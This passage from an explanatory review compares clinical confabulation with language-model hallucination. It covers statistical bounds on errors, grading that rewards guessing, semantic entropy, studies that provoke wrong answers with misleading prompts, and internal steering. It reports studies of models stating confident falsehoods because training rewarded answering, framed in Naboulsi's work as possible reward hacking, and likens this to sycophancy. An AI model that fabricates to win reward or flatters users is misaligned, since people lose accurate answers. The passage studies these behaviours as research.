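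*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), by a group in Groningen, makes a more detailed comparison. The group expects false answers when a model lacks information, when a prompt is vague, and when a question contains a trick or needs several steps. Leading questions can mislead both people and models. Eyewitnesses asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other may later remember broken glass, and a model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism may accept the premise. The group also describes an "editor" in the human mind that checks a retrieved memory against other memories and the current task. They argue that models are weak at this kind of checking because they cannot verify facts as they write or trace where a statement came from.

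De Boer and colleagues argue that clinical confabulation and model fabrication are alike mainly in observable behaviour, and that the underlying mechanisms are "fundamentally different". Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, calls model hallucinations "structurally identical" to the confabulations of a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, arguing that both the brain and the model commit to an output without a step that checks it. Borrill finds the same fault in email and file synchronisation. A description that fits all four is too general to explain why a patient packs a suitcase or why a model gives one date rather than another.

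The Groningen view is easier to defend, but it treats confabulation as filling gaps in memory, and the patient studies only weakly support that as a general explanation. Gap-filling by a language model may therefore resemble the textbook idea of confabulation more than the confabulation of many real patients.

A deeper difference is that a language model has no autobiographical memory. The woman in Bern misplaced memories of her own life, whereas a model's weights hold associations drawn from other people's writing. Some chatbots now keep notes about a user between conversations, but de Boer and colleagues point out that these are explicit records and not part of a continuing self. Memory misplacement in a model must therefore mean using a learned association for the wrong question, such as giving a namesake's birthday. Reality filtering, which sorts memories by whether they concern the present,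 has no obvious counterpart in a model.

Neurologists can study healthy volunteers to learn what a confabulating patient's brain did before it was damaged. A newly trained language model that fabricates has no lesion and has lost no earlier ability, and the same computation produces its true and false answers. Researchers must therefore compare the model's correct and incorrect answers, or interfere with its workings and observe what changes. Unlike neurologists, they can repeat an experiment on an exact copy.

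Confabulation is sometimes called "honest lying", which implies that the patient believes the story, but it is unclear whether a model believes anything it states. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief behind them. Tests can measure how stable an answer is, but a stable answer doesn't establish belief, since a model may repeat it only because its software always picks the most likely token. Patients also vary in how firmly they hold their stories, and many drop them readily.

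Borrowing the word has also caused confusion within AI research. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for answers that stay wrong under any rewording of the question or change in sampling. If any such change brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. By their definition, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

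### What each clinical mechanism predicts

Despite these differences, each clinical mechanism yields predictions that tests on a model could contradict.

| | Gap-filling | Memory misplacement | Monitoring failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the error appears | On facts that are rare or absent in the training text, and on invented people and things | On questions that resemble a more familiar one, or that name someone with a better-known namesake | Wherever a faulty answer comes up, even if the model would reject that answer when asked to check it |
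| Effect of rewording | The answer stays wrong, though it may change | A wording that weakens the misleading cue brings out the right answer | Little, unless the new wording prompts a check |
| Effect of sampling again | The answers scatter | The same wrong answer keeps returning | No pattern of its own |
| Internal activity | Few signs of recall about the subject | Signs of normal recall, but of the wrong association | A sign that the answer is doubtful, with little influence on the output |
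| Remedy that should work | Supply the fact, or teach the model to abstain | Reword the question, or weaken the competing association | Add a check, or let the existing sign of doubt control the answer |

Gap-filling most likely explains an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the paper that opened with Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. If a model has never learned the term, rewording the question should not help it answer correctly.

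When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", people often answer "two" even though they know that Noah built the ark. De Boer and colleagues report that language models may do the same. The question resembles a familiar one closely enough to bring up its answer, which is misplacement, and the speaker doesn't notice the wrong name, which is a failure of monitoring.

As the Moses question shows, one error can belong in two columns. The predictions are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. A model that has learned nothing about a person may still tend to repeat the same guess, which would look like a fixed association. If two learned associations are about equally strong, the answer may vary even though the model has learned the right one, as may happen with sotorasib. Luck can also mislead, since a model that picks birthdays at random has about an 8 per cent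 chance of getting the right one at least once in 30 attempts. One test is therefore weak evidence, and several tests that agree are much stronger.

Kim and colleagues predict that simple changes to the prompt or the sampling will correct semantic illusions, while correcting errors that persist through every rewording will require new information. If both groups of errors responded equally well to both remedies, there would be little reason to separate them.

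### Errors from learning to predict text

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, make the most developed case for a common origin. Part of their argument concerns pretraining. They prove that a model that predicts its training text well will still produce some falsehoods, even if the text contains none. The proof compares the task of generating statements with the simpler task of judging them.

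The judging task uses a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

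The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

If a person's birthday never appeared in training, one date is true and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, and rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate when judging is one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, for producing a date. A random guess fails at almost exactly the same rate, so a model that cannot recognise the right date can produce it only by luck.

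A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly, because real text is full of dates. Its δ would be large, so the formula would not guarantee any errors. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model that gives its favoured statements too much or too little probability overall can improve its predictions by rescaling them. Base models therefore fabricate as a result of doing well at the task they were built for, another reason to be wary of comparing them to damaged brains.

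For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory also implies that the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Although the model has seen those facts, their number indicates how many others it has not seen. Alan Turing worked out that the share of observations made only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of something new. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived an early form of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the later papers add questions and the option of abstaining.

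Suppose the training text has 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of them about people whose birthday appears only once. About one in five further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will then concern someone whose birthday never appeared, and the model can only guess. The exact result subtracts allowances for lucky guesses, for the finite amount of data and for poor calibration:

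error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training statements, and the result holds with at least 99 per cent probability. If s is 20 per cent and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed error rate is at least 18 per cent with 100 million statements but only about 8 per cent with one million. With a thousand, the formula guarantees no errors at all above zero. The rule that 20 per cent of facts seen once means 20 per cent errors is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship.

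Invented references do not fit this pattern. Models are notorious for making them up, yet few references should appear only once, because authors list their articles on web pages and CVs and other authors cite them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They explain miscounted letters similarly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The word reaches the model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and found one D.

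Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to questions unlike those in training, problems too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time, and mistakes in the training text. Their theory unifies fabrication in a limited sense, since one inequality covers every case but several different causes can make the judging task hard.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues blame its partial failure to do so on right-or-wrong grading. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

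They propose to tell the model in each question how much a wrong answer costs. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. For a model with probability p of being right:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence.

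| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80 per cent sure should answer and one that is 60 per cent sure should abstain. Under ordinary grading, even a model that is 1 per cent sure should answer.

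The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini, which almost never abstained, answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranked higher, despite making more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose to 21.8 per cent, just ahead of o4-mini, and its wrong ones to 76.7 per cent. The figures before and after this change imply that about 43 per cent of its original answers were correct, but only about 9 per cent of the extra ones. It had therefore been abstaining mostly where it would have been wrong, which requires some monitoring of its answers. More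 than half of its original answers were still false, so the monitoring was poor.

Stating a penalty does not make a model weigh its confidence properly either. In February 2026 the group tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained every time. The models may have been unable to estimate their own confidence, or their training may have made them answer regardless, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

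The same experiment shows how ordinary grading can discourage a remedy. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. With no rule stated, this method reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### Replies and extensions

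These experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't show that rewards during training cause fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate what a model can do from what training has rewarded. Naboulsi asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions. Some questions called for well-known works, some for real but little-cited ones, and some for works that do not exist. A model can rarely recall works of the last two kinds, so if fabrication came only from lack of knowledge, it should be about equally common for both.

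Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Overall, fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where the temptation to fabricate was strongest, but the results did not show this pattern. The results fit the incentive theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that post-trained models follow instructions to supply citations. Base models may fabricate fewer references partly because they give fewer references of any kind. Naboulsi acknowledges that a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

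Other theorists have looked for unavoidable errors that do not depend on calibration or on facts missing from the training text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a closed world and the simpler task of recognising whether an item belongs to a stored set. When storage is limited, even the best use of it accepts some false items. This may explain fabricated references better than the birthday argument, since a model could have read a title many times and still lack the space to store it exactly.

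*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) treats a language as a set of valid strings that an algorithm must learn from examples. For some collections of languages, an adversary can choose a target language for which the algorithm never produces a valid new string. This worst-case result has little bearing on ordinary questions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid all falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because a program that abstains fails to match the truth without stating anything false.

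The broadest one-cause theories try to cover more than fabrication. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that fabrication is formally the same problem as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. In both, the model optimizes for an easily observed proxy, such as fluency or agreement, instead of truth or honesty. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, attributes the errors of both brains and models to prediction from incomplete information. That may well be right, but the same process also produces their correct answers, so it cannot explain why some predictions fail and others succeed.

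Reviews of the field tend to list several causes. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), which covers models that reason in writing before they answer, lists rewards for answering as one of five hypothesized causes. Two of the others, that unchecked claims accumulate and that relevance outweighs evidence, resemble monitoring failure and misplacement. It also notes that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct itself, so a fair test must count corrections as well as new errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) surveys proposed sources that range from statistical limits to difficulty in learning new facts. It also cites evidence that a model asked whether a premise supports a conclusion may instead rely on a learned association, answering according to whether the conclusion appeared in its training text.

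Many researchers seem to share this view. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 lead authors of papers on hallucination, 19 ranked the distinction between a model lacking a fact and misapplying it as the most important. Farquhar and colleagues go further and say it is unhelpful to group arbitrary errors, learned misconceptions, lies told for a reward and failures of reasoning together.

### One origin, several mechanisms

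The statistical theory is compatible with distinct mechanisms because it does not describe how a model computes an answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that their proof depends neither on next-word prediction nor on any particular kind of network. A result that holds for every possible model bounds the rate of errors, but it cannot show what happened inside a particular model when it gave a wrong date.

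The formula for pretraining errors also explains some errors better than others. Suppose that a model is certain that a person has a namesake's birthday, rather than spreading its guesses over the year. It accepts that false date and rejects the true one, so its error rate when judging dates is slightly above one half. But it has put all its probability on a date that the real text never gives for that person, which makes δ equal to 1. The terms cancel and the guaranteed minimum is exactly zero, although the model is wrong every time. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't predict this error as it does scattered guesses. Across a whole training set, errors of this kind could offset one another in δ, and Kalai and colleagues can attribute them to a poor model. However, that is a second explanation, and it doesn't specify what is poor about the model.

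Grading that rewards guessing could explain why a model states a doubtful date instead of abstaining, but not why it chose that date. A model may have a usable signal of doubt and answer anyway because training rewarded answers, or it may have no such signal, which would be a failure of monitoring. Changing the rewards should help in the first case. In the second, it could at best teach the model to abstain more often on all questions.

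The patients in the Geneva study all had amnesia but did not all confabulate in the same way, so a shared condition can have several outcomes. Similarly, a single language model's errors all share one training history. If some errors disappear when the question is reworded and others disappear only when the missing fact is supplied, that shared history cannot explain the difference.

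## Behavioural tests: does the model know the answer it gets wrong?

HW had been married for more than 30 years, so his doctors could be sure he had once known roughly how long it had been. Researchers cannot be as sure that a language model has learned a fact, because they cannot search its weights for it. Instead, they repeat the question, reword it or put something misleading before it, and see how the answers change. The model has probably learned something relevant if the right answer appears even occasionally, and it may have learned nothing if the right answer never appears, but neither inference is safe on its own.

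### Counting meanings

The best-known test measures how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* measures this variation as semantic entropy, which takes three steps to calculate.

Researchers begin by asking the question ten times, with a sampling setting that lets the answers differ. They then sort the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer implies another and the reverse, and if both hold, the two answers go into the same group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. Finally, they calculate the entropy of the groups, where p is the probability of each group:

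semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If the model's token probabilities are available, the researchers add up the probabilities of the answers in a group to find p. Otherwise they use the group's share of the ten answers. With invented counts, the simpler version works like this:

| Ten answers to "What is the target of sotorasib?" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten name the same protein variant | 0 |
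| Six name KRAS G12C and four name KRAS G12D | 0.67 |
| All ten name different targets | 2.30 |

High semantic entropy should predict an error, because a model that has learned a fact well tends to give the same answer each time. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic problems, among other tasks, using open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They scored each method by AUROC, on which 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy over the exact words, without grouping by meaning, averaged 0.69. The grouping sometimes goes wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method counted two different answers and wrongly flagged an error.

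The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that change with the random seed (the number that determines how the software samples). They attribute these errors to a lack of knowledge. The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a popular misconception from its training text.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

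In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for errors on questions that a model had already shown it could answer. They took 30,000 questions each from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions collections and put them to Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

Each model answered every question six times, after reading three sample questions with correct answers. If all six answers were right, the researchers counted the question as known. If all six were wrong, they attributed the error to a lack of knowledge. They set aside questions with both right and wrong answers, which made up about 5 per cent of a trial sample.

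They then asked the known questions again after a different introduction, and counted any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

| What the model read first | Known TriviaQA questions answered wrongly | Known Natural Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A request for accurate, factual answers | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A plea for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother | 4–6% | 9–13% |
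| A story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three questions with false answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Even a request for accuracy caused some errors. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when asked to be accurate. When two models both knew the answers to a set of questions, the questions they later got wrong overlapped by only 10 to 36 per cent. The failures therefore depend on what each model has learned, and not only on the questions themselves.

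Ignorance caused many more of the errors. Llama got 7,356 TriviaQA questions wrong in all six first attempts, but made only 1,675 errors on known questions, even after reading false answers. On Natural Questions, the figures were 14,739 and 1,104.

Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of flaws in the text corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and the introduction, but only 1 to 3 per cent of errors from ignorance. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because a change of introduction had produced the errors despite knowledge, and one would expect a further change to undo some of them.

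The label "ignorance" also covers errors based on real associations. When asked for Manchester United's longest-serving captain, Gemma named Roy Keane both with and without the false examples. The right answer is Bryan Robson, but Keane also captained the club, so Gemma's answer was a real association misapplied to this question rather than a random name. Other researchers call this kind of error an associated hallucination. Because a model can misplace a real association even when it lacks the right answer, a test that only checks whether the right answer ever appears cannot distinguish gap-filling from memory misplacement.

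### Certain and still wrong

Semantic entropy would detect errors made despite knowledge if models were always uncertain when they made them. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested this on seven models, including versions trained to follow instructions and one with 27 billion weights. As before, they selected questions the models could answer correctly, then repeated each question after either the story about the weak student or a child's request for help with a school project.

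Researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors counted as certain by these cutoffs. Models trained to follow instructions were more certain when they were wrong. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

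These cases could have been noise, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors after both introductions. The overlap was only 7 to 36 per cent, but it was always higher than the overlap between random selections of errors, which ranged from 2 to 13 per cent. Models therefore reliably give confident wrong answers to some questions they can answer correctly.

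This study also suggests that the first study's rates of 4 to 24 per cent may be too high. Both studies checked whether the model's reply contained the exact expected answer, so a synonym could look like an error. In the later paper, the team applied strict filters and discarded between 10 and 45 per cent of the apparent errors, though some of those were probably real.

When a model gives a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly, the error looks more like a misplaced memory than gap-filling, because one wrong answer dominates even though introducing the question differently brings out the right one.

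### Rewording the question

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues combined repeated sampling with systematic rewording. They began with questions that a model had answered wrongly and used AI to write 30 rewordings of each, checking that none changed the meaning or gave a hint. They combined the rewordings with three instructions, all asking for a short answer, and five sampling settings, which gives up to 450 ways of asking one question. Every wrongly answered question then received one of three labels:

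| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one attempt gives the right answer |
| Expressed uncertainty | No attempt is right, and at least one declines to answer or admits doubt |
| "Confabulation" | Every attempt gives a wrong answer without admitting doubt |

"Persistent error" is a plainer name for the last group and does not clash with the clinical term.

The questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and the models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). Semantic illusions made up 62 per cent of the wrongly answered questions, persistent errors 36 per cent and expressed uncertainty 2 per cent.

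This seems to contradict the 2024 study, in which ignorance caused most errors, largely because the two teams defined knowing differently. Knowledge in a language model is a matter of degree. Simhi and colleagues required six right answers out of six, while Kim and colleagues required one from any wording. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly in 17 per cent of rewordings and Llama in 13 per cent. The 2024 procedure would have counted hardly any of these questions as known.

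### An invitation to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues then added a fourth instruction, in which they asked the model for the most likely answer but told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Persistent errors fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent. Semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64 per cent.

The obvious interpretation is that a sign of doubt was present for nearly all the models' persistent errors, but did not affect their answers until the prompt asked for it. That would be a particular kind of monitoring failure. It would also fit the experiment in which GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining once Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit.

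However, the labelling rule may make the shift look larger than it is. A single "I don't know", in any wording and at any sampling setting, moves a question from persistent error to expressed uncertainty. A model that admitted doubt once and confidently gave a false answer in every other attempt would get the same label as one that always abstained.

The labels also don't show whether the models expressed doubt selectively. Because one right answer outranks any number of abstentions, a model could have said "I don't know" just as often on semantic illusions without changing the share of questions labelled that way. To show that the doubt is informative, researchers would need to measure how often the same instruction makes the model abstain on questions it usually gets right.

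The invitation also did nothing for people who asked the question without it. Adding an instruction cannot change the answers given under the other three, so at least 30 of the 32 percentage points of expressed uncertainty come from questions that the model had previously answered only with confident falsehoods. Kim and colleagues do not count these cases as hallucinations, but a user who asked the original question would have received a hallucinated answer.

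Both of their models are small. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models, including commercial ones released in 2026, for their willingness to answer without knowledge. A quarter of the 3,000 questions concerned invented people, places and works, much like the questions about Princess Lolita. The rest asked about events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or a value the researchers had blacked out of a document.

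Claude 4.5 Haiku gave an unqualified false answer to 11 per cent of the questions and GPT-4o mini to 65 per cent. Newer models did not always do better. The rate was also 11 per cent for the older Claude 3 Haiku, and it was 63 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The automatic scoring made the differences somewhat larger than human judges found, and the researchers excluded any answer for which a model had first reasoned at length. Almost all the models could find the missing value once the researchers restored it to the document, so an inability to read does not explain the false answers. Because no model could have known the answers to questions about invented things, such large differences are more likely to come from how developers trained the models, including any training to abstain, than from how much the models had learned.

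### Which errors the methods corrected

If semantic illusions and persistent errors have different causes, they should respond to different remedies. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers. Some compare several answers to the same question, as semantic entropy does. Others read or alter the model's internal activity, and a few supply outside knowledge, for instance by giving a small model evidence gathered with a larger model's help. The researchers gave each method only the original question, without the rewordings or the labels.

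The table shows averages for the methods that rely on an uncertainty estimate. "Missed" is the share of wrong answers that a method failed to flag, and "corrected" is the share of flagged errors that it turned into right answers.

| | Semantic illusions | Persistent errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, labels without the invitation | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| Missed, labels with the invitation | 36% | 50% | 31% |
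| Corrected, labels without the invitation | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Corrected, labels with the invitation | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |

The gap in correction is wide and consistent, but the gap in detection is neither. The detection gap appears only after the invitation has removed most of the persistent errors from the group, leaving those on which the models never admitted doubt. The methods also varied so much that a difference of 14 or 15 points in their average is little evidence about any one of them.

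Only the methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors, about 20 per cent. This agrees with the prediction that a model needs an outside source for facts it lacks. But these methods corrected semantic illusions even more often, and they failed on most persistent errors. Kim and colleagues suspect that the supplied material often did not contain the missing fact.

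Some of the gap in correction follows from the definitions. A persistent error is one that no rewording fixes, so methods that work through the prompt might be bound to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that alter the model's computation without rewording the prompt. That is a fair answer, but it leaves out the effect of trying again. Retrying with a reworded prompt would correct the median semantic illusion 13 to 17 per cent of the time and would never correct a persistent error. A method that corrects 30 per cent of semantic illusions does better than retrying, but by less than the comparison with 4 per cent suggests.

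By the standard used for patients, the correction rates show a single dissociation. Rewording helps with semantic illusions but not with persistent errors, and no remedy worked better on persistent errors than on semantic illusions. The same results could come from a single scale that runs from facts a model has learned fairly well to facts it has not learned at all, just as a scale of severity could explain the cases of David, Bruno and Clara.

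The detection results come closer to a double dissociation. Methods based on the model's internal activity caught persistent errors more often than semantic illusions, while methods based on signs of doubt in the answer itself caught semantic illusions more often. This pattern would be hard to explain with a single scale. However, the comparison covers four methods of the first kind and two of the second, and one method belongs to both groups.

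### How many rewordings are enough?

A question counts as a persistent error only until someone finds a wording that the model answers correctly. With more attempts, some persistent errors will become semantic illusions, so the labels seem to depend on how many wordings the researchers try.

Kim and colleagues accept this. Later rewordings cannot undo a right answer, so adding more can only move questions out of the persistent-error group. They therefore treat the share of persistent errors as an upper limit on the knowledge that a model cannot reach, and describe the labels as diagnostic aids that do not reveal a fixed property of the model. They also report that the labels settle quickly, with those based on ten rewordings agreeing well with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Changing the sampling settings had little effect on the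 labels. Llama's labels agreed 85 per cent of the time, even though its answers matched word for word only 34 per cent of the time. The gap in correction rates remained whatever the number of rewordings.

This makes ten rewordings a reasonable choice in practice. It is weaker evidence that the labels are final, because the ten came from the same pool of 30. A kind of rewording that the AI that wrote the pool never produced might still bring out an answer.

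Luck creates the opposite problem, because guesses can be mistaken for knowledge. If a question has 20 plausible answers and the model picks one at random each time, it has a 40 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts and a 79 per cent chance in 30. More rewordings therefore make this mistake more likely. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. They could reduce this risk by requiring several right answers, or by comparing the success rate with the number of plausible answers. Without such checks, "semantic illusion" probably covers some gap-filling on easy-to-guess questions as well as failures to use real knowledge.

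### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues call an error a confabulation because the answer keeps changing. Kim and colleagues do so because the answer never comes right. The definitions agree on some errors and conflict on others:

| What happens when researchers ask again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Closest clinical mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary and are sometimes right, as with sotorasib | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Uncertain: weak memory or a lucky guess |
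| Answers vary and are never right, as with Kalai's birthday | Confabulation | Confabulation | Gap-filling |
| One wrong answer keeps returning until a rewording brings out the right one | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion | Memory misplacement |
| One wrong answer keeps returning whatever the wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Memory misplacement, or a falsehood learned in training |

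Gap-filling predicts that a model's answers will both vary and stay wrong. Both teams have gap-filling in mind, but each team's definition uses only one of these features. Only errors with both, such as the three dates for Kalai's birthday, are good candidates for gap-filling.

Errors with one feature are harder to interpret. Gemma might give the same wrong answer about Roy Keane however the question is worded. Kim's test would then put that answer in the same category as the guessed birthdays, even though it came from a real association.

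The confusion matters in practice because the two definitions lead researchers to different tools. Sampling the same question again would expose the changing birthdays but miss a fixed misconception. Rewording the question would correct some semantic illusions, but not the birthdays or the misconception. Researchers often don't test rewording. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 15 per cent concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of these had never tested whether a different wording would be enough.

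### False answers written by a person

Detectors also need false answers for training, and many datasets get them by telling a language model to write falsehoods. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that such text carries traces of the instruction, so a detector may learn to recognise falsehoods written on request instead of ordinary errors. Marín based an alternative on the clinical idea of provoked confabulation. A non-expert answered from memory 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance, law and programming, and Marín paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length.

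The writer was healthy and answering on request, so these are not confabulations in the clinical sense. They resemble the answers patients give when asked about Princess Lolita.

Marín tested detectors built on sentence encoders, programs that turn a text into a point in space so that texts with similar wording and subjects lie close together. A detector succeeded if the correct answer lay closer to the question than the false one, which would happen half the time by chance. Four encoders succeeded in 88 to 97 per cent of cases on HaluEval, a standard collection of falsehoods written by ChatGPT, but in only 69 to 78 per cent on the human answers. A different kind of detector, which checks whether one text follows from another, succeeded in 57.5 per cent.

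High scores on HaluEval are therefore a poor guide to performance on other falsehoods, but Marín's explanation for the drop is doubtful. Marín also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, and the encoders succeeded on 73 to 76 per cent of those, about the same as on the human ones. If an instruction to write falsehoods left traces that made them easy to spot, Claude's answers should have been easier to detect than the person's. Marín's measurements show that HaluEval's false answers stray much further from the correct ones, which is a simpler explanation for the drop.

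The detectors' success also depended on the type of question. They scored 88 per cent on questions about how the world works, but only 57 per cent where answers follow a fixed template, as in programming. For example, when asked about a database command that groups rows, the writer described splitting a query between several machines, in the same style as a correct explanation. All these results come from one English speaker, whose guessing habits may not be typical.

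Gap-filling may draw on misplaced knowledge. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the writer described a process that corrects the folding of proteins. The writer did not know the answer and filled the gap with real knowledge of a neighbouring subject.

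## Studies of internal signals: does the model check what it is about to say?

A false answer counts as a monitoring failure only if the model had a usable internal signal that the answer was doubtful. Rewording the question cannot show whether it had one, because a model without the signal and a model whose signal has no effect will give the same false answer. Researchers have therefore examined models' hidden states while the models answer, and altered those states to see whether the answer changes.

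### Finding a feature and changing it

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a hidden state is a list of 2,304 numbers, and each number helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the model's hidden states, rewrites this list in a more readable form. It converts the hidden state into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the few entries that are not:

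hidden state ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a pattern of 2,304 numbers), and each a measures how strongly that direction is present. Many directions are active mainly on text with a recognisable theme, and researchers call these features. They name a feature by reading the passages on which it is active, so the name is an interpretation that needs testing. The usual test is steering, which adds more of one direction while the model runs:

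new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × d

If a feature really marks unfamiliar names, raising it should make the model decline a question about someone famous.

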